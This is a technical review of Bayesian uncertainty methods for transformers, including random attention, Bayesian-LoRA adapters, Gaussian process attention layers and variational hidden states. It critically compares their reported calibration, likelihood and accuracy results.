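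Cinquin found that training converged much better when the sharpness started very low, at about 0.0009. At that value, nearly every draw puts all the weight on a single position, so training starts close to hard attention.

A second version uses a small network to compute a separate sharpness for each query from that query's row of attention weights, so the spread still depends only on those weights. This version raised the log-likelihood on MNIST and part-of-speech tagging but lowered it on both synthetic series in the paper.

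### A likelihood that is too good

Dirichlet attention has by far the best log-likelihood on the one-step series, but its variance error of 0.430 is about 30 times that of ordinary training. The square root of that error is 0.66, so the predicted variance is typically off by more than the true variance of 0.5.

The likelihood itself is also hard to believe. No forecast based only on past values can beat the true process on average, and for Gaussian noise with variance 0.5 the true process scores

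−½ log(2πe × 0.5) = −1.07 per step,

or −25.7 over 24 steps. With 80 test series, chance would typically shift this average by about 0.4. Concrete dropout, at −25.77, is close to the limit. Dirichlet attention, at −22.04, is well beyond it.

The same thing happens on one of the extra series in the thesis, where the process switches at random between two rates. Dirichlet attention scored −15.93 there, although the limit is below −19.6. Either the forecasts had access to future values or the score wasn't calculated as a true predictive likelihood. Either way, these scores aren't evidence that Dirichlet attention fits the data better.

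On the five-step series, the improvement from −26.57 to −24.84 does not exceed any such limit, but the variance error rose slightly, from 16.9 to 17.9. On the real tasks, random attention performed about as well as ordinary training. Dirichlet attention lowered ECE from 3.0 to 2.9 points on part-of-speech tagging but raised it from 2.2 to 3.1 on MNIST. These results are much better than those from Gaussian inference over parameters, but they don't justify replacing an ordinary transformer.

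### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Cinquin also tested whether predictive entropy could pick out difficult inputs. The language test used hand-made sentences with and without ambiguous parts of speech. In "the big green fire truck", for instance, "fire" could be a noun or an adjective. The image test compared ordinary MNIST digits with deliberately ambiguous digits and with pictures of clothing. Each score is the probability that a difficult input has higher entropy than an ordinary one.

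| Method | Ambiguous sentences | Ambiguous digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.622 | 0.823 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 0.621 | 0.848 | 0.923 |
| Gaussian parameters | 0.816 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.718 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Dirichlet attention | 0.718 | 0.796 | 0.875 |

Gaussian inference over parameters did best on ambiguous sentences, although it labelled 10 percentage points fewer words correctly. Judging by the reported accuracies, the set seems to contain only about 30 sentences, so the ranking is uncertain. On images, the ensemble did best. Concrete dropout scored 0.832 on ambiguous digits, slightly above ordinary training, but only 0.835 on clothing. None of the other distributions over parameters or attention matched ordinary training on either test. Random attention therefore did not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs in this comparison.

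### Small adapters for large language models

Most recent work starts from a trained model and makes only a small part of it random. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps a pretrained matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are much cheaper to train. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random. They generate each one from a small random matrix U, which has 9 × 9 entries in the main tests:

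A = T₁UT₂ + noise, and likewise for B.

T₁ and T₂ are learned matrices that expand U to the right size. The approximate posterior over U starts as a Gaussian, and a small invertible network reshapes it. The KL term mostly concerns U, so training doesn't require inferring a separate distribution for each pretrained parameter.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. WinoGrande-S contains sentences with an ambiguous reference, and ARC-C contains science questions. For the last three columns, Lin and colleagues trained the adapters on another set of science questions and tested them on professional and academic exams. All columns except the first give ECE.

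| Method | Accuracy, WinoGrande-S | WinoGrande-S | ARC-C | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 68.0 | 30.8 | 26.1 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian parameters | 56.5 | 21.8 | 26.2 | 22.4 | 28.1 | 27.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 66.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

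On familiar data, Bayesian-LoRA has the best ECE on only two of six tasks, and temperature scaling beats it on two. On WinoGrande-S, where its ECE is best, its negative log-likelihood is still worse than temperature scaling's (0.79 against 0.68). Bayesian-LoRA does better on unfamiliar data, where its ECE is lower than temperature scaling's on five of six datasets, although the Laplace approximation beats it on three.

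The method also lowered ECE on mathematics problems, from 12.2 to 5.8 in a 14-billion-parameter model and from 9.0 to 6.3 in a 30-billion-parameter one. Training took 1.23 times as long as with an ordinary adapter, and prediction with four draws took 2.8 times as long.

Plain Gaussian inference over the adapters was still only slightly more accurate than chance on WinoGrande-S, but it was more accurate than the ordinary adapter on ARC-C. These results support a weaker version of the 2021 result, that learning many independent parameter distributions is still unreliable even from a pretrained starting point. Restricting the distribution to a small matrix seems to help more than giving it a flexible shape. Removing the reshaping network from Bayesian-LoRA raised its ECE on one task only from 5.7 to 5.8, although accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

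### Random experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to the second matrix of each expert after fine-tuning. The variance of a prediction is then approximately

JΣJᵀ,

summed over the selected experts, where Σ is the covariance of an expert's parameters and J measures how strongly they affect the output for this input. As in the w × x example, the variance depends on the input without a separate network to predict it.

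On WinoGrande-S, the method reduced ECE from 31.2 to 3.1 in a Qwen model and from 32.6 to 2.5 in a DeepSeek model, while an ensemble reduced it only to 24.7 and 25.8. Dialameh and colleagues say their method has the best ECE on every test for the DeepSeek model, but on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, ECE rose from 10.1 to 11.5. They name temperature scaling as a baseline but give no results for it, so the comparison leaves out the serious competitor that needs the least compute.

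The 2021 conclusion therefore no longer holds for parameter distributions in general. It was already too broad to fit the Laplace approximation and concrete dropout, and the newer methods work on models thousands of times larger. However, neither the adapter nor the expert experiments include a model with random attention weights, so they don't show that distributions over parameters work better than distributions over attention. The 2021 experiments on tiny transformers remain the more direct comparison.

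### A random key matrix for patient records

In *A Multi-target Bayesian Transformer Framework for Predicting Cardiovascular Disease Biomarkers during Pandemics*, Inekwe, Mkandawire and colleagues (2025) place a distribution over a matrix W that transforms the keys, although they describe their method as a distribution over attention weights. Each entry of W has a learned Gaussian distribution, a standard Gaussian prior and a KL penalty. The attention weights vary only because they are computed from the transformed keys.

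The model predicts blood pressure, body mass index, cholesterol and long-term blood sugar from the records of 304 patients. Removing the random matrix increased the average error for three of the four measurements but reduced it for cholesterol, from 0.0059 to 0.0039 on a normalised scale. The test set had about 60 patients, so differences like these are weak evidence.

Inekwe and colleagues evaluate only the size of prediction errors. They plot uncertainty bands and interpret wide ones as signs of noisy measurements or unfamiliar cases, but they do not test how often the bands contain the true value. A clinician would need to know that before relying on them.

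### What random parameters offer a reader

Random parameters are more clearly related to epistemic uncertainty than random attention weights are, but a reader can't tell from the standard deviation of one matrix entry which word or measurement caused the uncertainty. If the queries and keys are random, as in Bayesian-LoRA, one could compare attention maps across draws to see which links are stable. This would show how attention varies, but not whether attention explains the answer.

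Dialameh and colleagues come closer to locating uncertainty by leaving one quarter of the layers out of the Bayesian treatment at a time. In the Qwen model, ECE rose from 5.8 to 13.5 when the first quarter was left out and to 6.6 when the last was. They conclude that early experts hold more information relevant to uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that changes in early layers pass through all the later ones, so leaving them out removes more of the total variation.

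A different use of parameter distributions aims to make attention heads more distinct. Standard heads can end up attending to much the same words. In *Repulsive Attention* (An, Lyu and colleagues, 2020), each head's parameters count as one sample from a shared posterior. The update for head i averages two terms over all heads j:

−κ(θⱼ, θᵢ)∇U(θⱼ) + ∇κ(θⱼ, θᵢ).

Here θ stands for a head's parameters, U is the negative log of the posterior density up to a constant, and κ measures how similar two heads are. The term with ∇U moves heads towards parameters that fit the data, and the other term pushes similar heads apart.

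In an LSTM model, the method raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 69.3% to 71.7% and the average distance between the heads' outputs from 0.25 to 1.66. In a small transformer for German–English translation, it raised BLEU from 34.4 to 35.2, but training took 13% longer. The Bayesian interpretation is loose, because the model combines all its heads into one prediction instead of averaging the predictions of separate samples, and so gives no measure of uncertainty.

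For one four-star review, nearly all the standard heads attended to "amazing", while the repulsive heads also attended to "downfall" and a remark about the service. The repulsive heads' attention map is more informative. To find out whether those words influenced the predicted rating, An and colleagues would have had to remove them or block the heads that attended to them.

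## Gaussian processes as attention layers

The variance of a Gaussian process grows with distance from the points where its value is known, unlike the spread of random attention weights, so several groups have rebuilt the attention layer as a Gaussian process. How useful this variance is depends largely on which points count as known.

### Variance that grows with distance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, usually with mean zero, and a kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is

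κ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2),

which is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Nearby inputs therefore have similar outputs, and distant ones have almost unrelated outputs.

Suppose someone observes a value of 2 at x = 0, with noise variance σ² = 0.1. The posterior at a new input x has mean 2κ(x, 0) / 1.1 and variance 1 − κ(x, 0)² / 1.1. At x = 0, the mean is 1.82 and the variance is 0.09. At x = 1, they are 1.10 and 0.67. At x = 3, they are 0.02 and almost exactly 1, so the posterior there nearly matches the prior.

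With many observations y at inputs X, the posterior at new inputs * is

mean = K\*ₓ (Kₓₓ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = K\*\* − K\*ₓ (Kₓₓ + σ²I)⁻¹ Kₓ\*,

where each K is a matrix of kernel values between two sets of inputs. The variance doesn't contain y, so for a given kernel and noise level it depends only on where the observations are. Inverting the matrix for N observations takes time proportional to N³.

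### Attention as a posterior mean

An attention layer multiplies a matrix by the value vectors, and each entry of that matrix compares a query with a key, much as a kernel compares two inputs. Before the softmax normalises it, the entry is exp(q · k / √d), where d is the number of components. This is a valid kernel if the same learned matrix produces both queries and keys. Kernel attention leaves out the normalisation and computes

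F = K_qk v.

The entries in a row of K_qk need not sum to one, so they are not attention weights in the strict sense.

*Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Chen and Li, 2023) identified this output with the posterior mean of a sparse Gaussian process. A sparse Gaussian process avoids the large inversion by summarising the data with a few inducing points, locations Z where the function has unknown values u. The approximate posterior q(u) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and the resulting mean at inputs X is K_XZ K_ZZ⁻¹ m. With the queries as inputs, the keys as inducing points, and v = K_kk⁻¹ m, this mean becomes K_qk v.

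So far this is only a change of names, because m = K_kk v gives a suitable mean for any value vectors. What the layer gains is a variance:

K_qq − K_qk K_kk⁻¹ K_kq + K_qk K_kk⁻¹ S K_kk⁻¹ K_kq.

The first term is the prior variance. The second subtracts the variance that knowing the function exactly at the keys would remove, and the third adds some of it back because the function values there are uncertain. With a single key, a kernel value of 0.61 and S = 0.1, the variance is 1 − 0.37 + 0.04 = 0.67.

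Each component of each head's output has its own process. Chen and Li draw the outputs by reparameterisation, pass them to the next layer and maximise

ELBO = E[log p(y | F)] − Σ E[KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))],

where F is the last layer's output and the sum runs over layers and heads. As in Bayesian attention modules, each KL term has an exact formula once the earlier layers' outputs have been drawn. Training adjusts the values, the covariances S and the network that produces the queries and keys.

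### Keys shared by all inputs

In self-attention the keys change with every sequence, so the covariance S changes too, and each sequence of length L needs its own L × L inversion. Chen and Li therefore add a set of M "global" keys, which are learned in training and shared by all inputs. The mean uses both sets of keys, but the variance uses only the global ones. For each head, this cuts the time for a sequence from order L³ to order L²M, plus a single inversion of order M³. They found that M could usually be about the average sequence length divided by the number of heads. If M grows with length in this way, the time still grows cubically, though with a smaller constant.

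The global keys also make the variance more useful, because it now measures a query's distance from locations fixed during training. An unfamiliar token can therefore receive a variance close to the prior's. This isn't guaranteed, since the network may map an unfamiliar token to a query near a global key. Chen and Li suggest borrowing a remedy from SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which puts an approximate Gaussian process only on the output layer and constrains the rest of the network to preserve distances.

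They trained their models from scratch on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), on film reviews (IMDB) and on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). The method improved calibration on all four tasks compared with ordinary training of the same kernel attention, at similar or better accuracy. A Laplace approximation on the last layer had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the method on CIFAR-100 and CoLA. They averaged ECE over the probabilities of all classes, not just the predicted one. With 100 classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero, so the error looks very small and can't be compared with ordinary ECE values.

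In a comparison of eight methods for out-of-distribution detection on six pairs of image datasets, sparse Gaussian process attention had an average rank of 4.5 (lower is better), against 6.2 for ordinary training, 5.7 for Monte Carlo dropout and 4.3 for the Laplace approximation. A deep ensemble of ordinary models did much better than a single Gaussian process model, with an average rank of 1.7, and an ensemble of Gaussian process models came first at 1.3.

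### Asymmetric attention

These layers use one projection for both queries and keys because a covariance matrix must be symmetric. Ordinary attention doesn't have to be symmetric, so "she" can attend strongly to "Maria" while "Maria" hardly attends to "she".

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, handle asymmetry with two processes. Their method, KEP-SVGP, builds two symmetric matrices from an attention matrix K. Take a small example in which position 1 gives position 2 a weight of 0.3 and receives only 0.1 in return:

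K = [0.7 0.3; 0.1 0.9]

KKᵀ = [0.58 0.34; 0.34 0.82]

KᵀK = [0.50 0.30; 0.30 0.90]

An entry of KKᵀ compares how two positions distribute their attention, and an entry of KᵀK compares how two positions receive it. Either matrix can serve as the covariance of a Gaussian process. Their eigenvectors are the left and right singular vectors of K, respectively. The layer adds or concatenates the outputs of the two processes.

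Using the s leading singular vectors as inducing features also reduces computation. The matrix to invert becomes diagonal, so the inversion takes time proportional to s instead of s³. The network learns to produce the projections directly, with an auxiliary loss that is zero at the exact solution, so it never has to compute the full attention matrix. The total time then grows linearly with sequence length.

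To save more time, KEP-SVGP drops part of the variance. If H holds the leading singular vectors, the approximate posterior has mean Hm and covariance HSHᵀ, which omits the prior variance that these vectors don't explain. Chen and colleagues argue that this remainder is small because attention matrices are close to low rank. But a position that the leading vectors barely cover gets almost no variance, whereas a full Gaussian process would make it uncertain.

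Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, connect queries and keys through a shared hidden process instead. For hidden locations O, the output is

K_QO (K_OO + σ²I)⁻¹ K_OK (K_KK + σ²I)⁻¹ v.

Read from right to left, the formula estimates the hidden process at O from the values at the keys, then predicts the output at the queries from that estimate. The formula doesn't treat queries and keys as the same points, so they can have different projections. The exact version takes cubic time, so Bui and colleagues also derive a sparse one. They report that both versions outperform earlier Gaussian process transformers on a range of tasks.

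### Random features and linear cost

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* reduces the cost by approximating the kernel. A kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs can be written as an average of cosines over random frequencies ω:

κ(x, x′) = E[cos(ω · (x − x′))].

Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each cosine is the dot product of two features of x with the same two features of x′. Drawing M/2 frequencies therefore gives every token M features, and the L × L kernel matrix is approximately ΦΦᵀ, where Φ has L rows and M columns. A standard matrix identity then replaces the L × L inversion with an M × M one, so the total time is of order LM². With 4,096 tokens and 64 features, LM² is 4,096 times smaller than L³.

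This layer treats the keys of the current sequence as observed inputs and their value vectors as noisy observations. The basic version ties queries to keys, and a second version applies the same approximation to the correlated processes of Bui and colleagues.

| Layer | Growth in time with length L | Queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | L² | separate |
| Sparse Gaussian process | L³ | tied |
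| Sparse Gaussian process, global keys | L²M + M³ | tied |
| KEP-SVGP | L | separate |
| Correlated processes, exact | L³ | separate |
| Correlated processes, sparse | L² | separate |
| Random features, basic | LM² | tied |
| Random features, correlated | LM² | separate |

In a benchmark of single layers on a 24 GB GPU, the sparse correlated version ran out of memory beyond 512 tokens, and sparse Gaussian process attention ran out beyond 1,024. The random-feature layers ran at 4,096 tokens, the longest length tested.

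The frequencies, which the paper calls spectral points, are also latent variables, so in principle they need their own approximate posterior q and a KL term. When the researchers tried a flexible q, it usually collapsed to the prior, and training became noisier and less stable. They therefore set q equal to the prior and trained the prior's mean and variances directly.

They give no measurements of the collapse, which may have a harmless cause. If training could also adjust the prior in those runs, it could have reduced the KL term by moving the prior towards q, without fitting the data any worse. Either way, the final objective has no KL term. It is an average log-likelihood over random draws, like the objective Heo and colleagues used for patient records, and it doesn't reward the model for keeping any uncertainty about the frequencies.

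### Accuracy and calibration with random features

The researchers compared the layers in small transformers with five blocks, four heads and 128-dimensional embeddings. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, one of their three image tasks, and SST-2, one of their three text tasks. NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and ECE is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, SST-2 | NLL | ECE |
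|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 71.5 | 0.837 | 6.5 | 77.5 | 0.599 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.5 | 0.814 | 6.2 | 77.5 | 0.555 | 12.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.3 | 0.819 | 6.4 | 78.1 | 0.535 | 10.7 |
| SNGP | 72.7 | 0.807 | 6.3 | 78.9 | 0.641 | 13.2 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 66.5 | 0.948 | 2.5 | 78.5 | 0.592 | 12.7 |
| Random features, basic | 75.9 | 0.713 | 4.6 | 78.9 | 0.546 | 10.5 |
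| Random features, correlated | 73.7 | 0.802 | 6.6 | 79.0 | 0.532 | 10.1 |

The basic random-feature layer was more accurate than ordinary attention on all six datasets and had the best log-likelihood on all three image tasks. Its advantage was smaller on text, where dropout did about as well on SST-2 and temperature scaling had the best log-likelihood on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts.

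Allowing asymmetric attention brought no clear benefit. The correlated version was less accurate than the basic one on four of the six datasets, and its gains on the other two were within the variation between repeated runs. Tied queries and keys may therefore restrict a transformer less than researchers studying asymmetry assume, at least at this size.

The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 models on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. At the highest severity, the basic random-feature model had an accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 16.0, compared with 50.3% and 20.9 for ordinary attention and 44.1% and 16.1 for sparse Gaussian process attention. The random-feature model was best on both measures, but its ECE more than tripled from 4.6 on clean images, so its uncertainty did not rise enough to match its errors. The researchers did not include dropout or temperature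 scaling in this test, and neither comparison included an ensemble.

### The diffusion-inspired alternative

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) object in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* that Gaussian process layers treat each attention step separately. The feed-forward network and normalisation step between two such layers have no distribution of their own. In a KEP-SVGP model, Dao and colleagues found that the correlation between early and late features fell quickly from layer to layer, and they think this is why such models can lose accuracy.

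DIRECTOR draws on diffusion models, which turn random noise into data through many small random steps computed by one network. It regroups the layers of a trained transformer so that each block ends with attention, and treats each block's output as a Gaussian that depends on the block's input. One small transformer block, applied repeatedly and given a step number each time, is then trained to reproduce the whole sequence of steps. The loss adds the KL divergences between the original and new steps to the ordinary classification loss. For images, the new network has 2.7 million parameters instead of 6.24 million, but its attention still takes time proportional to L².

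In the next table, the image models have seven layers and the text models have five. Dao and colleagues used the best KEP-SVGP setting for each dataset, which sometimes had Gaussian processes in only the last layer.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, IMDB | ECE, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.8 | 12.5 | 52.9 | 30.7 | 7.0 | 26.4 |
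| Temperature scaling | 83.8 | 9.2 | 52.9 | 17.1 | 2.9 | 23.2 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 75.6 | 1.9 | 52.8 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 26.2 |
| KEP-SVGP | 84.5 | 10.9 | 57.1 | 21.3 | 5.5 | 25.0 |
| DIRECTOR | 84.7 | 5.2 | 60.9 | 21.4 | 3.2 | 12.9 |

Sparse Gaussian process attention again has the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 and again loses accuracy, here by 8 points. Chen and Li reported no such loss, so the loss seems to depend on the architecture and training settings.

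DIRECTOR's figures in this table come from models that already had KEP-SVGP layers. On CIFAR-10 it started from a model with these layers throughout and an ECE of 7.0, not from the model in the row above, whose ECE was 10.9. When it started from an ordinary transformer, its ECE was 9.7, 22.3, 5.4 and 23.9 on the four tasks. Temperature scaling had better ECE and log-likelihood on all four. DIRECTOR's accuracy gains are more convincing, although some of them could come from the extra training of a second network rather than from handling uncertainty better.

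The same paper tests whether models trained on CIFAR-10 can recognise unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC, with unfamiliar images as the positive cases.

| Model | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.616 | 0.734 | 0.673 |
| KEP-SVGP, all layers | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| KEP-SVGP, last two layers | 0.883 | 0.777 | 0.884 |
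| DIRECTOR, from the last-two model | 0.921 | 0.794 | 0.914 |

Putting Gaussian processes in every layer made detection worse on two of the three sets, contrary to what the theory predicts and what Chen and Li found for their method. The results are noisy, with standard errors of up to 9 points on house numbers for the models shown. In the published table, Monte Carlo dropout also has exactly the same scores as the ordinary transformer, so one of those rows is probably a mistake.

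Both groups ranked images by the model's output probabilities, not by the variance of the attention layers, so their tests don't show whether that variance rises on unfamiliar inputs.

### Noise in twelve patches

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* tests the variance itself on one CIFAR-10 image, which the model classified as a bird. The model divides the image into 256 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, with one token per patch. The researchers added Gaussian noise to 12 patches and compared the variance of every token in the last layer before and after, averaging over four heads and 30 pairs of passes. Both passes in a pair used the same random frequencies, so that a different draw couldn't cause the change.

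In one test the noise was on the bird, and in another, matching noise was on the background. In both, the variance rose mainly around the 12 noisy patches, and the model still predicted "bird".

The test shows that the variance can locate a local disturbance, but the formula suggests a narrow reading of it. When queries equal keys, the layer multiplies the values by the matrix

W = K (K + σ²I)⁻¹,

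and the posterior variance of token i works out to σ²Wᵢᵢ, the noise variance times the weight that the token puts on its own value. Suppose σ² = 0.1 and three tokens have keys at −1, 0 and 1. With the kernel from the start of this section, the token at −1 has weights of 0.86, 0.10 and −0.04, and its variance is 0.086. (The negative weight also means that W can't be read as shares of attention.)

A token unlike all the others has a variance of 0.091. If ten tokens have identical keys and resemble no others, each has a variance of only 0.0099. The variance therefore measures how unusual a token is within its own image. Random noise makes a patch unlike its neighbours, so the variance should rise locally. An unfamiliar texture that filled the whole image could still produce low variance, because the formula compares its patches only with one another. Chen and Li's global keys are better suited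 to detecting that case because they stay the same across images.

The variance also gives little information about the decision. It rose for noise on the bird and for noise on the background, although neither changed the predicted class, and its formula contains neither the value vectors nor the label. Finding out whether a patch matters to the prediction would require a faithfulness test, in which one removes or replaces the patch and checks whether the prediction changes.

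One image with artificial noise doesn't show whether token variance is higher on naturally ambiguous regions, such as a bird half hidden by leaves, or whether images with high variance are misclassified more often. It would also help to compare the variance map with a simpler one, such as each token embedding's distance from the image's average embedding, which might locate the noisy patches just as well in an ordinary transformer.

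## Gaussian distributions over hidden states

A Gaussian process computes a token's variance from its similarity to other points. In a simpler design, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden state. Both take little computation, but the meaning of the variance depends on the training objective.

### Words as regions

Gaussian representations of words are older than the transformer. In *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, Vilnis and McCallum (2014) gave each of about 280,000 words 50 means and 50 variances instead of a single vector. They wanted a word's variance to reflect how broad or ambiguous its meaning is, so that a broad word could contain a narrower one. KL divergence can measure containment because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. Suppose "eagle" and "bird" both have mean zero in one dimension, with variances of 0.25 and 4. KL(eagle ‖ bird)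 is 0.92 and KL(bird ‖ eagle) is 6.11, so "eagle" fits inside "bird" much better than "bird" fits inside "eagle".

On a test of whether one word entails another, KL divergence had an average precision of 0.80, against 0.73 for a measure that used only the means. The variances also looked sensible. "Mix" and "sound" had the largest variances among the neighbours of "rock", and "electroclash" had the smallest. Word frequency did not fully explain the variances, since the uncommon word "coldness" had a large one, which Vilnis and McCallum attribute to its several senses.

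However, some of the variance seems to come from the training method. The model has no prior or posterior. Training only requires a word's Gaussian to match a neighbouring word's Gaussian better than a randomly chosen word's. Common words like "such" ended up with very large variances, even though they had much smaller variances than rarer words when these were calculated directly from the surrounding words. Vilnis and McCallum suggest that the training objective forces the Gaussians of frequently sampled words to spread out.

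*Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model* (2017) introduced a prior for each word and a posterior for each occurrence in context. A transformer's hidden states also depend on context, so the variance of a Gaussian over a hidden state should describe what remains uncertain in a particular sentence, not the full range of a word's meanings.

### Variational neurons

*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) keeps attention deterministic and puts Gaussians in the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes vectors after attention. Each unit of this network computes a mean μ_q and a standard deviation σ_q from its input and a short memory of its earlier states. It then draws z = μ_q + σ_qε and decodes z into an activation, which the layer projects back to the size of the embedding.

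The prior is also Gaussian, with a mean μ_p that a learned function computes from the unit's previous prior mean and previous draw. The KL term therefore penalises a unit for departing from what its own recent states would predict. The full training loss is

L = L_LM + βL_KL + L_control + αL_AR,

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss and L_AR belongs to the learned prior. L_control keeps the "latent energy", the average of μ_q², within a target band. If the energy is very low, the random path carries little information, and if it is very high, training becomes unstable.

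The experiments trained small three-layer models with fixed GPT-2 word embeddings on stories written in response to prompts. Ruffenach's follow-up, *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026), repeated the comparison with a context of only 24 tokens and 12 random passes per prediction. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token and the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

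| Data | NLL, deterministic | NLL, variational | ECE, deterministic | ECE, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 examples | 5.67 | 5.47 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Follow-up, 1% of the corpus | 5.67 | 5.64 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| About 20,000 examples | 4.81 | 4.67 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The variational model had the better likelihood in every comparison, although the gain in the follow-up was small. Its calibration was better in the first two comparisons but worse in the largest. This may be because averaging over random passes lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model trained on little data but not one that is already well calibrated.

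In the largest comparison, the deterministic model did best after three of five passes through the data and then began to overfit, while the variational model was still improving at the end. The noise may therefore have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, as dropout does. Ruffenach does not compare the variational model with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble or temperature scaling.

Ruffenach also reports a mutual information of 0.136 for the variational model and almost zero for the deterministic one, whose repeated passes all give the same prediction. In the 2,000-example comparison, the variational model's mutual information was higher, at 0.183. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data increase, but other training settings may also have differed between the two runs.

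### Layers that stop contributing

Ruffenach's most useful contribution to interpretation is a set of measurements for each layer. The output head combines all three layers with learned weights. The next table shows these weights and each layer's KL term. Runs A and B are two further variational models trained on about 20,000 examples.

| Run | Perplexity | Weights of layers 1, 2, 3 | KL of layers 1, 2, 3 |
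|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 examples | 198.3 | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.21, 0.06, 0.03 |
| About 20,000 examples | 105.3 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.19, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Run A | 114.1 | 0.91, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.19, 0.00 |
| Run B | 112.4 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.00, 0.00 |

In the best model, the latent variables in layers 2 and 3 have almost completely collapsed to their priors. Because the prior is learned, this alone doesn't prove that they carry no information, but in Run B the latent energy of those layers was also only about 0.00002, so their means were close to zero for every input. In Run A, the second layer stayed active and predictions were slightly worse. Language modelling evidently does little to favour random states in the deeper layers, and L_control did not prevent the collapse.

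### Noise on visual tokens

A vision-language model turns an image into visual tokens and feeds them to a language model along with the user's question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning*, think that training such models only to predict text lets irrelevant visual detail into these tokens and leads to errors such as describing objects that aren't there. Their method makes the value vector v of each visual token random before attention mixes it with others:

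q(z | v) = N(v + Δ(v), σ_q²)

p(z | v) = N(v, σ_p²)

A small linear layer computes the shift Δ and the noise level σ_q for each token, while all tokens in a layer share the learned σ_p. For one component, the KL term is

½[(Δ² + σ_q²)/σ_p² − 1 + log σ_p² − log σ_q²].

The objective is the expected log-likelihood of the answer minus β times the KL terms of the affected layers. To avoid early collapse, β rises from zero to 0.0001 over the first half of training, and gradients do not flow through v in the prior. A further weight reduces both the KL penalty and the noise for visual tokens that receive much attention from the text. It also reduces both when that attention is concentrated on few tokens.

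The KL term doesn't measure how much visual information enters the hidden states, although Sun and colleagues say the method controls that amount. If Δ = 0 and σ_q = σ_p, the KL term is zero whatever the noise level. Both standard deviations could then shrink towards zero together without increasing the KL term, and z would contain all of v. The KL term mainly penalizes the layer for shifting v by much relative to σ_p. Sun and colleagues plot the KL term during training but do not report how much noise remained at the end.

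At test time, the model uses v + Δ(v) without noise, so it gives no uncertainty estimate for its answers. The relevant comparison is therefore of accuracy. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters, with and without the method, on 3.2 million image examples.

| Test | InternVL2 | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 45.1 → 45.7 | 46.4 → 47.6 | 44.4 → 45.3 |
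| MME (perception and reasoning, points) | 1,792 → 1,959 | 1,981 → 2,038 | 2,030 → 2,109 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 42.3 → 43.0 | 39.8 → 43.6 | 41.7 → 47.4 |
| MMStar (general) | 60.2 → 58.8 | 61.1 → 58.8 | 57.9 → 58.1 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.4 → 86.5 | 87.0 → 87.5 | 88.6 → 88.7 |

Across ten general, scientific and text-reading tests, the method improved 25 of 30 scores and lowered four. Most gains were about a point or less, and there is no measure of variation between repeated runs. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the gains were at most 0.5 points.

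It is unclear whether the noise causes these gains. Since only the shift Δ remains at test time, the obvious control is to train the same linear layer without noise. Sun and colleagues instead tested removing the adaptive weighting, which lowered the average score from 61.3 to 60.7, and replacing the prior's centre, which lowered it to 60.6. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.5. The choice of layers also matters. In a shorter test, applying the method to layers between 60% and 80% of the model's depth raised the average by 0.6%, while applying it to every layer lowered it by 0.9%.

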